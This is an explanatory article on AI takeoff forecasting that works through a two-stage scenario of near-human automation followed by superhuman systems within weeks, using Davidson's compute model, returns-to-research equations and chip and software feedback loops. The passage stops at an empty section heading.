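# AI takeoff in two stages: near-human automation over a year or two, then superhuman systems within weeks

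## The two-stage scenario and how fast it would have to go

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how long it would last. One hypothesis divides it into two stages. Over a year or two, AI systems become able to do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Then, within weeks, their successors become clearly better than the best human experts at nearly all of it. The short second stage depends on AI doing AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers in the field remain divided on whether such runaway progress is possible.

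### From partial automation to superhuman systems

The scenario runs in this order:

1. Partial automation: AI systems take over pieces of cognitive work, while people direct them and do the rest.
2. Near-human automation systems: AI could do most cognitive tasks about as well as skilled people, with some gaps left.
3. Automated AI research: developers set many copies of these systems to designing, coding and testing the next ones.
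4. The acceleration phase: each generation is better at AI research than the one before, the next arrives sooner, and near-human systems become superhuman within weeks.
5. Superhuman systems: AI is clearly better than the best human experts across nearly all cognitive tasks.

Partial automation has begun, at least inside the companies that build AI. By Anthropic's own count, the share of its approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, cites this count.

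"Near-human" and "superhuman" describe what AI could do if someone gave it the work, and the acceleration phase describes how fast that ability grows. Partial automation and automated AI research do require AI to be used, but use inside a handful of AI companies would be enough. The whole sequence could therefore happen without any hospital or law firm changing how it works, even though the word "automation" may suggest offices emptying out.

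Davidson (2023), in the *Takeoff speeds report*, distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff. Capability takeoff is how quickly AI abilities improve as AI systems collectively approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one. For the economy, he counts adding about $5 trillion a year to world output as significant, and a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, such as a roughly tenfold rise in the growth rate, as transformative.

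Fast capability takeoff makes fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can happen without the other. Regulation and safety worries might keep advanced AI out of the economy for decades. Adoption delays might also shrink as systems improve, so that the effects arrive quickly even if capabilities grew at a moderate pace. Physical constraints also limit the impact. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour with existing machinery and technology raises world output only about fourfold, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house.

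He also defines "could do": AI can "readily" perform a task if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would pay for themselves and an organisation that prioritised them could finish them within a year. A system can therefore count as able to automate a job before anyone has used it for that job.

People have often taken a long time to make full use of new technology. Productivity gains in American manufacturing trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and people checked. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.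 The two-stage scenario is about capability takeoff, so slow adoption in the wider economy is not evidence against it.

### Training, inference and effective compute

Developers train a modern AI system by running huge amounts of data through it on thousands of specialised chips and adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. Training largely determines how capable the system is, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. Running the finished system is called inference. Every answer or line of code it produces uses some chip time, so the chips available for inference determine how many copies can work at once.

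Both stages depend on computing power ("compute"). A developer can get more out of AI by adding chips, but this requires factories and data centres that take years to build. A developer can also get more out of a fixed stock of chips through software progress, which means better algorithms, data and training methods. Some of these improvements reduce the compute needed for training, so the same chips can produce a more capable system. Others reduce the compute needed for inference, so the same chips can run more copies of an existing system.

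Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while an improved chip design has to be manufactured first. If the acceleration phase lasted weeks, nearly all of the gain would have to come from software, a case forecasters call a software intelligence explosion.

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a system of given ability, effective compute doubles without any new chips. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency roughly every 4.5 months. At that rate, a fixed set of chips can do the work of about six times as many after one year and 256 times as many after three.

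### Good, Hanson and Yudkowsky

The statistician I. J. Good described a runaway in machine intelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument depends on a repetition Good left implicit, in which one AI builds a second, which builds a third, each better at AI research as well as at everything else. Good's passage has no near-human stage, because it begins with a machine already beyond every human. It also gives no rate, so the explosion he describes could take weeks or half a century.

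In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which keeps its inventions to itself and uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

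Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools in order to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in San Francisco, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. His tools did not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that a few key ideas are never enough, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights", which a large community of builders and users usually accumulates.

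Yudkowsky answered with what he called recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work or changes its own structure. He thought this explained much of why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he was unsure he understood the term and did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

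The Engelbart case is weaker evidence against the present scenario than it was against UberTool. People had to do all the thinking needed to improve on the mouse, and owning one did not make them cleverer, whereas near-human systems would do part of the thinking. The point about small insights holds up better. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. One firm would then have Hanson's large community of builders, but it would still lack the users, who are the ones who find out what is wrong with a tool.

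*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting AI to arrive somewhat as farming and industry did, with inventions building on one another over decades. Later writers argued that progress could be smooth and still fast. Sarma and colleagues point out that the "slow" takeoff the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined in 2018 would still be extremely rapid by historical standards. Davidson then modelled AI taking over research piece by piece. Sarma and colleagues report that, under a wide range of his assumptions, the passage from AI that helps slightly with research to AI that replaces researchers may take a few years rather than decades, even without a sudden breakthrough.

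Smooth curves can be far steeper than that. In the standard equation that Ord examines, the rate of improvement is proportional to capability raised to some power. When the power is above one, the curve stays smooth but passes every finite level before a fixed date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real systems to follow it to the end, since some limit would intervene. Still, an acceleration phase of a few weeks could happen without a discontinuity, which is a single-step jump well above the earlier trend.

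### The arithmetic of a short second stage

How much faster than before would progress have to run? Suppose that the gap between near-human and superhuman systems equals *G* years of progress at some earlier pace, and that developers cross it in *w* weeks. *G* years contain 52*G* weeks, so the average speed-up factor, meaning the pace during the crossing divided by the earlier pace, is

52*G* / *w*

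For a three-year gap and a six-week crossing, the factor is 156 weeks divided by 6 weeks, or 26. The table lists the factor for other gaps and crossing times.

| Gap, in years at the earlier pace | Crossed in 6 weeks | Crossed in 6 months (26 weeks) | Crossed in 2 years (104 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.7 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 years | 26 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 87 | 20 | 5 |

The speed required depends heavily on the size of the gap and the time allowed to cross it. Progress could fall to half its old pace and still cross a one-year gap in two years, but crossing a ten-year gap in six weeks would require 87 times the old pace. Chan and colleagues work out the case of a tenfold speed-up, at which a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. A steady tenfold pace fits the scenario's timescale of weeks only if the gap is about one year, since a three-year gap would take nearly sixteen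 weeks and a ten-year gap a full year.

The factor in the table is an average, so the pace peaks above it. If the pace climbs evenly from 5 to 47 times the old rate, it averages 26 times, and in the final days it is almost twice that average.

The size of the speed-up also depends on the date of the "earlier pace". If partial automation has already doubled the speed of AI progress by the time the acceleration phase begins, 26 times the original pace is only 13 times the pace of the month before. Two forecasters who measure from different years can therefore give very different speed-ups for the same scenario.

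Past progress came from both software and hardware, but the stock of chips would barely change in six weeks, so software would have to make up for the missing hardware growth. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train frontier models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. At the old rates, three years of progress includes 8 doublings of effective compute from software, at 4.5 months each, and another 6 to 8 from larger training runs. To fit all of them into six weeks, software efficiency would have to double about every three days. Overall progress would then run at 26 times its earlier pace, and software progress at roughly 45 to 51 times.

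This generously treats every doubling as equally useful. Some software advances help mainly in very large training runs, and Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of past software progress may include gains that only growing compute made possible.

### Why nobody agrees on the size of the gap

Every figure in the table depends on *G*, which nobody has measured and for which there is no accepted scale. Models of self-improving AI usually represent progress as a single quantity, software quality, which should cover both doing old tasks more efficiently and becoming able to do new ones. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to weigh the two.

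Ord further objects that much of the recent modelling tracks efficiency, so it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but not in intelligence itself. One can calculate a thousandfold increase in near-human researchers, but it takes judgement to say how many of them would equal one superhuman researcher, whether any number would, and how many years of progress "superhuman" represents.

The size of the gap between human-level and superhuman AI also depends on how human-level AI is defined. Among the definitions that Sarma and colleagues list, one requires systems that carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Another, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), requires systems that match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecaster who starts from the first definition has to include the progress from typical human to top expert in the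 gap, while one who starts from TED-AI does not.

The line is even less clear because AI abilities are uneven. AI could become superhuman at mathematics or computer security long before it is superhuman in general, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, a leading OpenAI model of September 2026, still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete. The more of these gaps a "near-human" system is allowed to have, the earlier that stage begins and the more work remains after it.

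Others expect a long transition between the two stages, whichever definition is used. Sarma and colleagues describe a "persistent bottleneck" position, on which a decade or more might separate AI that can fully automate research from AI that substantially exceeds people across virtually all domains. Returns to new ideas might diminish, or AI might be able to do little to speed up progress in hardware, data and theory. Critics reply that highly capable systems would find ways around many of these obstacles.

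That decade is calendar time with AI already helping, so in the formula it belongs in *w*, as 520 weeks or more, rather than in the size of the gap. If AI only doubled the pace of research throughout those ten years, the gap would equal twenty years of research at the old pace, and crossing it in six weeks would take an average speed-up of about 173.

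## How AI could come to automate most tasks within a year or two

The first stage of the scenario runs from AI that could do a modest part of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do nearly all of it. Davidson's 2023 model, which he built for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how long that would take. It first estimates how much more effective compute developers need to train AI that could do every cognitive task than to train AI that could do a fifth of them. It then divides that gap by the average rate at which the effective compute in the largest training run grows.

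### Lining up tasks by the compute they need

Davidson starts with every cognitive task people do for pay, meaning any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that happens in the brain. This includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not turning the wrench. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, so "20% of tasks" means tasks that accounted for 20% of that year's pay for cognitive tasks.

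He then orders the tasks by the effective compute needed to train AI that can do them. He measures this in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms. His best guess was 10³² FLOP for the first 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them. The second number is 10,000 times the first, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Davidson calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap.

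He admits that starting at 20% of cognitive tasks is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output, because about half of the $100 trillion total goes to labour.

To automate a task everywhere, developers also need enough chips to run a copy of the AI for every worker it replaces. In Davidson's model, a shortage of chips rarely delays automation, because training an AI takes so much more computing than running it. Chips that performed 10³⁶ operations in a four-month training run would perform about 10²⁹ a second. If one human-level system needs 10¹⁶ operations a second, the same chips could run ten trillion of them.

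### Why the gap might be narrow or wide

Davidson thought the gap could plausibly be anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude. It would be narrow if most tasks were about equally hard, or if one general skill, such as learning a new job from instructions, unlocked many of them together. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) gives a possible example using chimpanzees, whose brains have about a third as many synapses as ours. If chimps couldn't do 20% of our tasks even after evolution had optimised them for the work, a model three times larger might cross the whole gap. Training it would take about ten times the compute, or one order of magnitude more.

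Differences among people also suggest a small gap. A brain 10% larger is associated with about five extra IQ points. Davidson's extrapolation, which he calls heroic, is that a brain ten times larger would add about 120. A model ten times larger might need two orders of magnitude more training compute. But both comparisons put intelligence on a single scale, and AI is already far better than people at some tasks while failing at others that people find easy.

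The gap between partial and full automation may also be narrow because a fifth of someone's job is awkward to automate separately. The tasks depend on one another, and firms usually take decades to rearrange work around a new machine. If AI improved within a few years, they would not have time to do this. A system that could take over part of a job without much rearrangement might then be only slightly easier to build than one that could do the whole job.

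The gap would be wide if some tasks suited machines much better than others. AI learns a task more easily when examples are plentiful and answers are easy to check. Few examples exist of tacit knowledge, which skilled people use without writing it down. Long projects may also need a different kind of training, and Davidson estimates that practising on month-long tasks instead of ten-second ones could require about 100,000 times as much compute. Tasks where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as driving, need much more reliable systems than drafting emails does. Davidson counts the thinking involved in manual labour but not the physical work, and skills learned in simulation may transfer poorly to a real building site.

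There is a precedent for a wide gap between automating most tasks and automating all of them. Most people in 1700 worked in agriculture, and machines may since have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did then. The methods that achieved this were far from automating the rest.

Language models offer more direct evidence than comparisons with chimps or tractors because they are the kind of machine being forecast. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, which would take about five orders of magnitude more compute. This estimate still depends on one person's sense of how much better GPT-3 was.

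### Spending, hardware and software

Three quantities determine the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = spending × computing per dollar × software efficiency

Davidson expected investment to surge once AI could do about 6% of cognitive tasks, a moment he calls "wake-up". After that, he guessed, world spending on AI chips would double about every three years. The amount of computing each dollar buys would at first also double about every three years, then grow faster as spending on hardware research accumulated. Software efficiency would double every 2.2 years. Because these three factors multiply, their growth rates add, and together they would contribute about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

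Developers could also devote a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run. The share has a ceiling, but raising it could quickly cover about one order of magnitude. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for the remaining three, closing the gap would take about eight years. A gap of only two orders would take two or three years, because the larger share would cover one of them.

That calculation leaves out any help from AI. Davidson's full model treats human investment in more detail, which lengthens the transition to about 12 years. Adding AI's contribution to research and the economy shortens it to about five. He also ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. In the median run, AI went from 20% to 100% of tasks in 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years, and another tenth took more than 12.5.

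Davidson adjusted these results for things the model omits, such as sudden jumps in ability and delays in putting AI to work. In *What a compute-centric framework says*, he gave adjusted probabilities of about 25% that the crossing would take under a year, 50% that it would take under three years and 80% that it would take under ten. Assuming progress has no jumps, he gave about 15% for under one year and 60% for under five. A first stage of a year or two was therefore faster than he expected in 2023, but well within his range.

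A crossing in under a year looks more likely if human-level AI is easier to build. His probability rose to about 40% when he lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP. The gap can't be larger than the distance from today's systems to full automation, so a lower requirement limits its size. Developers also reach the gap while they can still greatly increase their share of the world's chips.

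The model is sensitive to other inputs too. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of research, because some duplicate each other's work or have to wait for one another. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* argues that Davidson made this penalty too small. Increasing it while leaving everything else unchanged moves the most likely date of full automation from 2040 to 2045.

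The model also spaces out the tasks oddly. If a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, but leaves the figure for 20% of tasks unchanged, the model's formula makes the tasks below 20% easier, and wake-up arrives about two and a half years sooner. But learning that the hardest tasks are harder is no reason to think the easy ones are easier. The model's dates for early milestones therefore deserve less trust than its broader finding that a continuous crossing could take only a few years.

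### The "crunch time" revision of 2025

Davidson guessed that wake-up would happen around 2034, but his dates were soon outdated. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay on the model, already described 2034 as far too late. In early 2025 a forecaster reran the model with newer inputs and called the period from wake-up to full automation "crunch time". At wake-up in this model, AI can do about 20% of AI research tasks.

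| | 2023 model | Early-2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute before wake-up | about 2.5 times a year | about 12 times a year |
| Training compute for full automation | 10³⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Date of full automation | about 2040 | about 2030 |
| Length of crunch time | about 4 years | 2 to 3 years |

The faster growth rates came from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that each year developers were using four to five times as much computing for training and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient. This change alone moved the projected date of full automation forward to late 2034.

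The forecaster arrived at the lower compute requirement by guessing that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then using Davidson's spacing of tasks to estimate how much more compute the rest would need. The supporting evidence was thin, mainly tests on short research-engineering problems and interviews with researchers. Assuming 1% instead, with a wider gap and slower growth, delayed full automation to about 2035, while assuming 10%, with a narrower gap and no slowdown, put it in 2026.

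The revision moved the date a decade earlier but shortened the transition by only a year or two. Davidson had already assumed that investment would surge after wake-up, so faster investment growth before then mostly made the surge come sooner. Evidence that AI is arriving early is therefore only weak evidence that the first stage will be short.

### What AI could automate and what firms do automate

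All of these durations describe what AI could do, and Davidson expected its use to spread more slowly. In his estimate, AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them, but organisations would take about ten years to go from using it in 20% of tasks to using it in more than 95%, assuming that the AI does what its developers intend. Workers and organisations that stood to lose from automation would resist it, and many people would hesitate to hand important decisions to machines, even with strong evidence that the machines were safe.

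AI research is likely to be automated faster than other work. An AI company that uses its own system to write code doesn't have to win customers' trust and faces few regulations. It may even prefer to use its best system to build the next one instead of selling it.

Revenue is therefore a poor measure of capability. In 2023, Davidson inferred from AI's market of less than $100 billion a year that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. But most organisations have priorities other than automation, so AI could have been capable of more than its sales suggested.

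### How partial automation speeds up research

Suppose that a research project consists of many tasks that each take a researcher the same time, one after another. AI takes over a share *f* of them and finishes its share instantly. The researchers still have to do the remaining 1 − *f*, so the project takes that fraction of its old time, and research speeds up by

1 / (1 − *f*)

| Share of research tasks automated | Speed-up |
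|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Automating the first half of the work only doubles the pace, but going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies it by ten, because the work left for people then takes a hundredth of the original time instead of a tenth. The last few tasks matter most because by then they take up nearly all of the remaining time.

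The formula assumes that people move to the remaining tasks at once and that those tasks take no longer than before. It also weights tasks by the time they take, so if AI can do 99 of every 100 tasks but the last one used to fill a fifth of the working day, research speeds up only fivefold. Waiting for an experiment or a training run counts as part of that remaining time.

Even a little time spent on the automated tasks greatly reduces the speed-up when most tasks are automated. If running the AI and checking its work takes 5% of the time people used to need for those tasks, the speed-up at 50% automation barely changes, from 2 to 1.9. At 99% automation it drops from 100 to about 17, and full automation gives only 20.

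The formula 1/(1 − *f*) may underestimate how much automation speeds up research. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy treats it as the minimum, because developers can use AI to do far more of the automated tasks than people ever did. For example, a researcher who can have AI write and test a thousand versions of a program may need less skill in choosing among them beforehand. If Davidson's best guess about how far this extra work can replace human work is right, the maximum is the cube of the minimum, so automating half the tasks would multiply the research done each year by between 2 and 8. He had only weakly relevant economic data for that guess. His guesses for the early stages of automation are close to the minimum, at about 1.3 times with 20% of AI research automated and 1.8 times with 40%.

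Davidson also uses a simple version of the model to show how the speed-up shortens the crossing. In this version, the crossing from 20% to 100% would take eight years without AI's help, spread evenly over the tasks. With AI's help, progress at each point is 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast.

| Part of the crossing | Without AI's help | With AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 60% of tasks | 4 years | 2.4 years |
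| 60% to 90% | 3 years | 9 months |
| 90% to 100% | 1 year | 18 days |

The whole transition shrinks from 8 years to 3.2, a factor of 2.5, which matches Davidson's simulation of the full model. Automating the first half of the tasks takes three quarters of that time. The 2025 revision shows a similar pattern, with AI hardly changing the overall pace until it can do more than 80% of research tasks.

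The 18 days are the least reliable number in the table. This estimate is based on the assumptions that AI speeds up everything, including building chip factories, and that the hardest tasks are no further apart than the easy ones. Adding the 5% for running and checking the AI lengthens the whole crossing by only about three months but doubles the final tenth to five weeks.

Near-human automation systems still can't do some research tasks, so the speed of research at the start of the acceleration phase depends on how much of the work those tasks make up. To cover three years of progress towards superhuman AI in six weeks, research would have to go 26 times faster on average. If automated tasks took no time at all, AI would have to do about 96% of research tasks to reach that speed. If running and checking the AI took 5% of the original research time, even automating every task would not be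 enough, so the systems would also have to become faster or better at research than the people they replaced.

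## When automated AI research makes its own progress faster

Once AI does AI research, any improvement in its software gives the developer more research labour, which can improve the software again. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The acceleration phase can happen only if the gain in labour outweighs the growing difficulty, so that each improvement arrives sooner than the one before.

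### The law of motion

Forecasters borrow an equation from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Let *S* be the level of AI software and *L* the amount of research labour. The percentage by which software improves each month is then

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *L*^λ × *S*^(−β)

The constant *c* sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects the penalty for working in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if it is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of *S* halves the percentage rate at which the same team improves software.

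With a fixed number of human researchers, *L* stays the same while *S* rises, so growth keeps slowing. The field has avoided this by adding researchers. After automation, software supplies the researchers. A doubling of *S* means any improvement that raises AI's research output as much as running twice as many copies would. On a fixed stock of chips, *L* therefore rises in proportion to *S*, and putting *S* in place of *L* gives

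growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(λ − β)

The outcome depends on whether λ is larger than β. Forecasters usually express this as the returns to research, *r* = λ/β.

- If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software adds more research capacity than the next doubling requires, so doublings come faster and faster.
- If *r* is exactly 1, the extra capacity just makes up for the extra difficulty. Every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential.
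- If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Software keeps improving, but progress fades.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is efficient enough to run two copies on the same chips. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the two copies need 3 months to write the next six papers, and four copies then need 4.5 months to write 18. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the waits are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but *r* is about 0.6 in the first and 1.7 in the second.

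They also consider a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The table gives the length of each doubling for several values of *r*, including two that they use, 0.7 and 3.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 days | 41 | 55 | 74 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 30 days | 27 | 24 | 22 | 19 |
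| 3 | 30 days | 19 | 12 | 8 | 5 |

These figures assume no penalty for parallel work. A penalty would bring every row closer to a steady 30 days, so any speedup or slowdown in progress would be more gradual.

Progress can still be fast even as it slows. With *r* at 0.7, software improves about 32-fold in ten months, which Eth and Davidson compare, very roughly, with what AI now gains in a year from software, better chips and higher spending combined. An *r* of exactly 1 would be a coincidence, unless people kept it there by restricting research when progress sped up and loosening the restrictions when it slowed, much as governments did with COVID restrictions.

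The human population once grew in this accelerating way. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, according to *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). More people could farm more land and think of better ways to farm it. Growth has since slowed because people chose to have fewer children, not because ideas became harder to find. An acceleration in AI could also end for reasons that the equation leaves out.

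### Estimating r from human research

Forecasters can estimate *r* before AI takes over research, because the same equation applies when humans do the research. When research labour grows at a steady rate, the rate at which software improves settles at *r* times that rate. If research labour grew by 20% a year and software improved by 30%, *r* would be 1.5.

Eth and Davidson gathered estimates for several kinds of software, most of them from Epoch AI.

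| Field | Estimated *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition (computing needed for training) | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan under given constraints | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

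They consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch's five fields to advanced AI, but the estimate for that field ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is 4, and it is much rougher. The typical class of algorithm became 28% more efficient a year on large problems, and this was divided by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which was about 7% a year. Nearly half of the classes hardly improved.

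Eth and Davidson then adjusted these numbers. Better training methods combine with other improvements, such as better prompting and running models faster, and this might double *r*. New abilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, might double it again. Their best guess was therefore about 1 to 4. They cut it to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had more computing power each year to test their ideas, whereas in a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips would stay fixed.

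In a related estimate, Davidson and Tom Houlden put *r* at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and colleagues cite this figure when they estimate about a 50% chance that the software loop would sustain accelerating progress by itself, if people don't slow it down.

The evidence is too weak to show whether the true value of *r* is above or below 1. None of the published estimates is for language models, although Eth and Davidson report that unpublished work at Epoch suggested an *r* at least as high as for image recognition. Counting researchers also ignores any change in how good they are. The adjustments are mostly judgement, and they are larger than the difference between 1.4 and 1.

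The image-recognition estimate measures the compute needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on the compute needed for inference. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether research reduces both at similar rates. They give the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of a software gain that depended on growing compute. It brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs.

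Even the equation may not hold at such high growth rates. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked such models against growth of a few per cent a year. A system that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

### More researchers or better ones

The simple equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so enough weaker researchers can always replace a better one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and replaces the single *r* with two.

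In his model, efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. Each has its own returns to research, and progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people delay the rest, while improving capability alone means the developer has to spread the same computing over more tasks.

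Tadepalli's model also gives a higher limit on the speed-up from partial automation than the basic formula, 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the automated share of research. With unlimited AI labour and his estimate of how well extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others, the limit is roughly 1/(1 − *f*) raised to the power 2.6. Halving the work left to people then raises the maximum pace of research about sixfold instead of twofold. Progress can keep accelerating even if AI never takes over the last task, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough.

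To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli used data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long a task can be, in skilled human working time, for a system to complete it with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled every four to seven months. He combined the trend with an assumption about how many research tasks there are of each length.

| | Central estimate | 95% range |
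|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

He then simulated many combinations of plausible inputs, and 49% of them produced a software intelligence explosion. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. The result depended most on how fast efficiency has been improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ about tenfold. The share of simulations with an explosion rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

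Tadepalli's 49% and the earlier 50% both draw on Epoch's research into image recognition and language models, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. If that research overstates past software progress, both estimates are too high. Tadepalli's model also covers only the computing used to run AI researchers, so a shortage of computing for training or experiments could prevent an explosion in cases where his simulations produce one.

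### The three feedback loops

AI could also speed up its own progress by improving chips and increasing their supply. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip-technology loop, it does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, so that factories can make better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories.

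| Loop | Main delay | Estimated *r* | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new system | about 1 | about 50% |
| Chip technology | many months to produce a new stock of chips | about 4 | about 65% |
| Chip production | years to build factories | above 1 | about 80% |

Only the software loop could run within weeks. A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but replacing the world's existing AI chips takes much longer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that manufacturers would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist, based on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling about every 12 months. Even the software loop is too slow if every improvement requires a three-month training run. It would have to rely on much shorter runs or on changes to already trained systems, such as fine-tuning, which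 adjusts a system with a short extra round of training.

Developers are also likely to automate software research first, because AI companies can observe their own workflows and generate the training data they need. Chipmaking happens at other companies, where much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to apprentices, and testing that knowledge requires physical experiments.

The software loop is the fastest but the least certain to accelerate. Davidson and colleagues estimate that past hardware research had an *r* of about 5, counting all of its inputs. Adjusting for the share of the work that is thinking, the extra ability that AI gains from better chips, and the easy improvements already made lowers this to about 4. But they give only a 65% chance that hardware progress will accelerate, because some experts think current chip technology is nearing its limits. In the production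 loop, twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, so any improvement in the robots' design raises *r* above 1, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

When several loops run together, their *r* values add. Suppose *r* is 0.6 for software and 0.5 for chip technology, and AI research labour is growing by 10% a year. Software then improves by 6% and chips by 5%. The amount of AI labour depends on both, so it grows by about 11% the next year. The two loops together can therefore sustain acceleration, although neither could alone. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops, again leaving out regulation and other human obstacles.

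*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, extends this to a network in which advances in one field make research in others more productive. It also adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes faster than exponential if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns, which can happen even if *r* for software is below 1. This result holds even when there are tasks AI can't yet do, as long as automation advances quickly enough.

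In one simple simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, a date at which its equations give infinite output. This supports the idea that progress could accelerate, but offers little support for a second stage lasting only weeks. Even if the result is right, that stage could still take years, because building new chips and reinvesting profits are slow.

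### The time each generation takes

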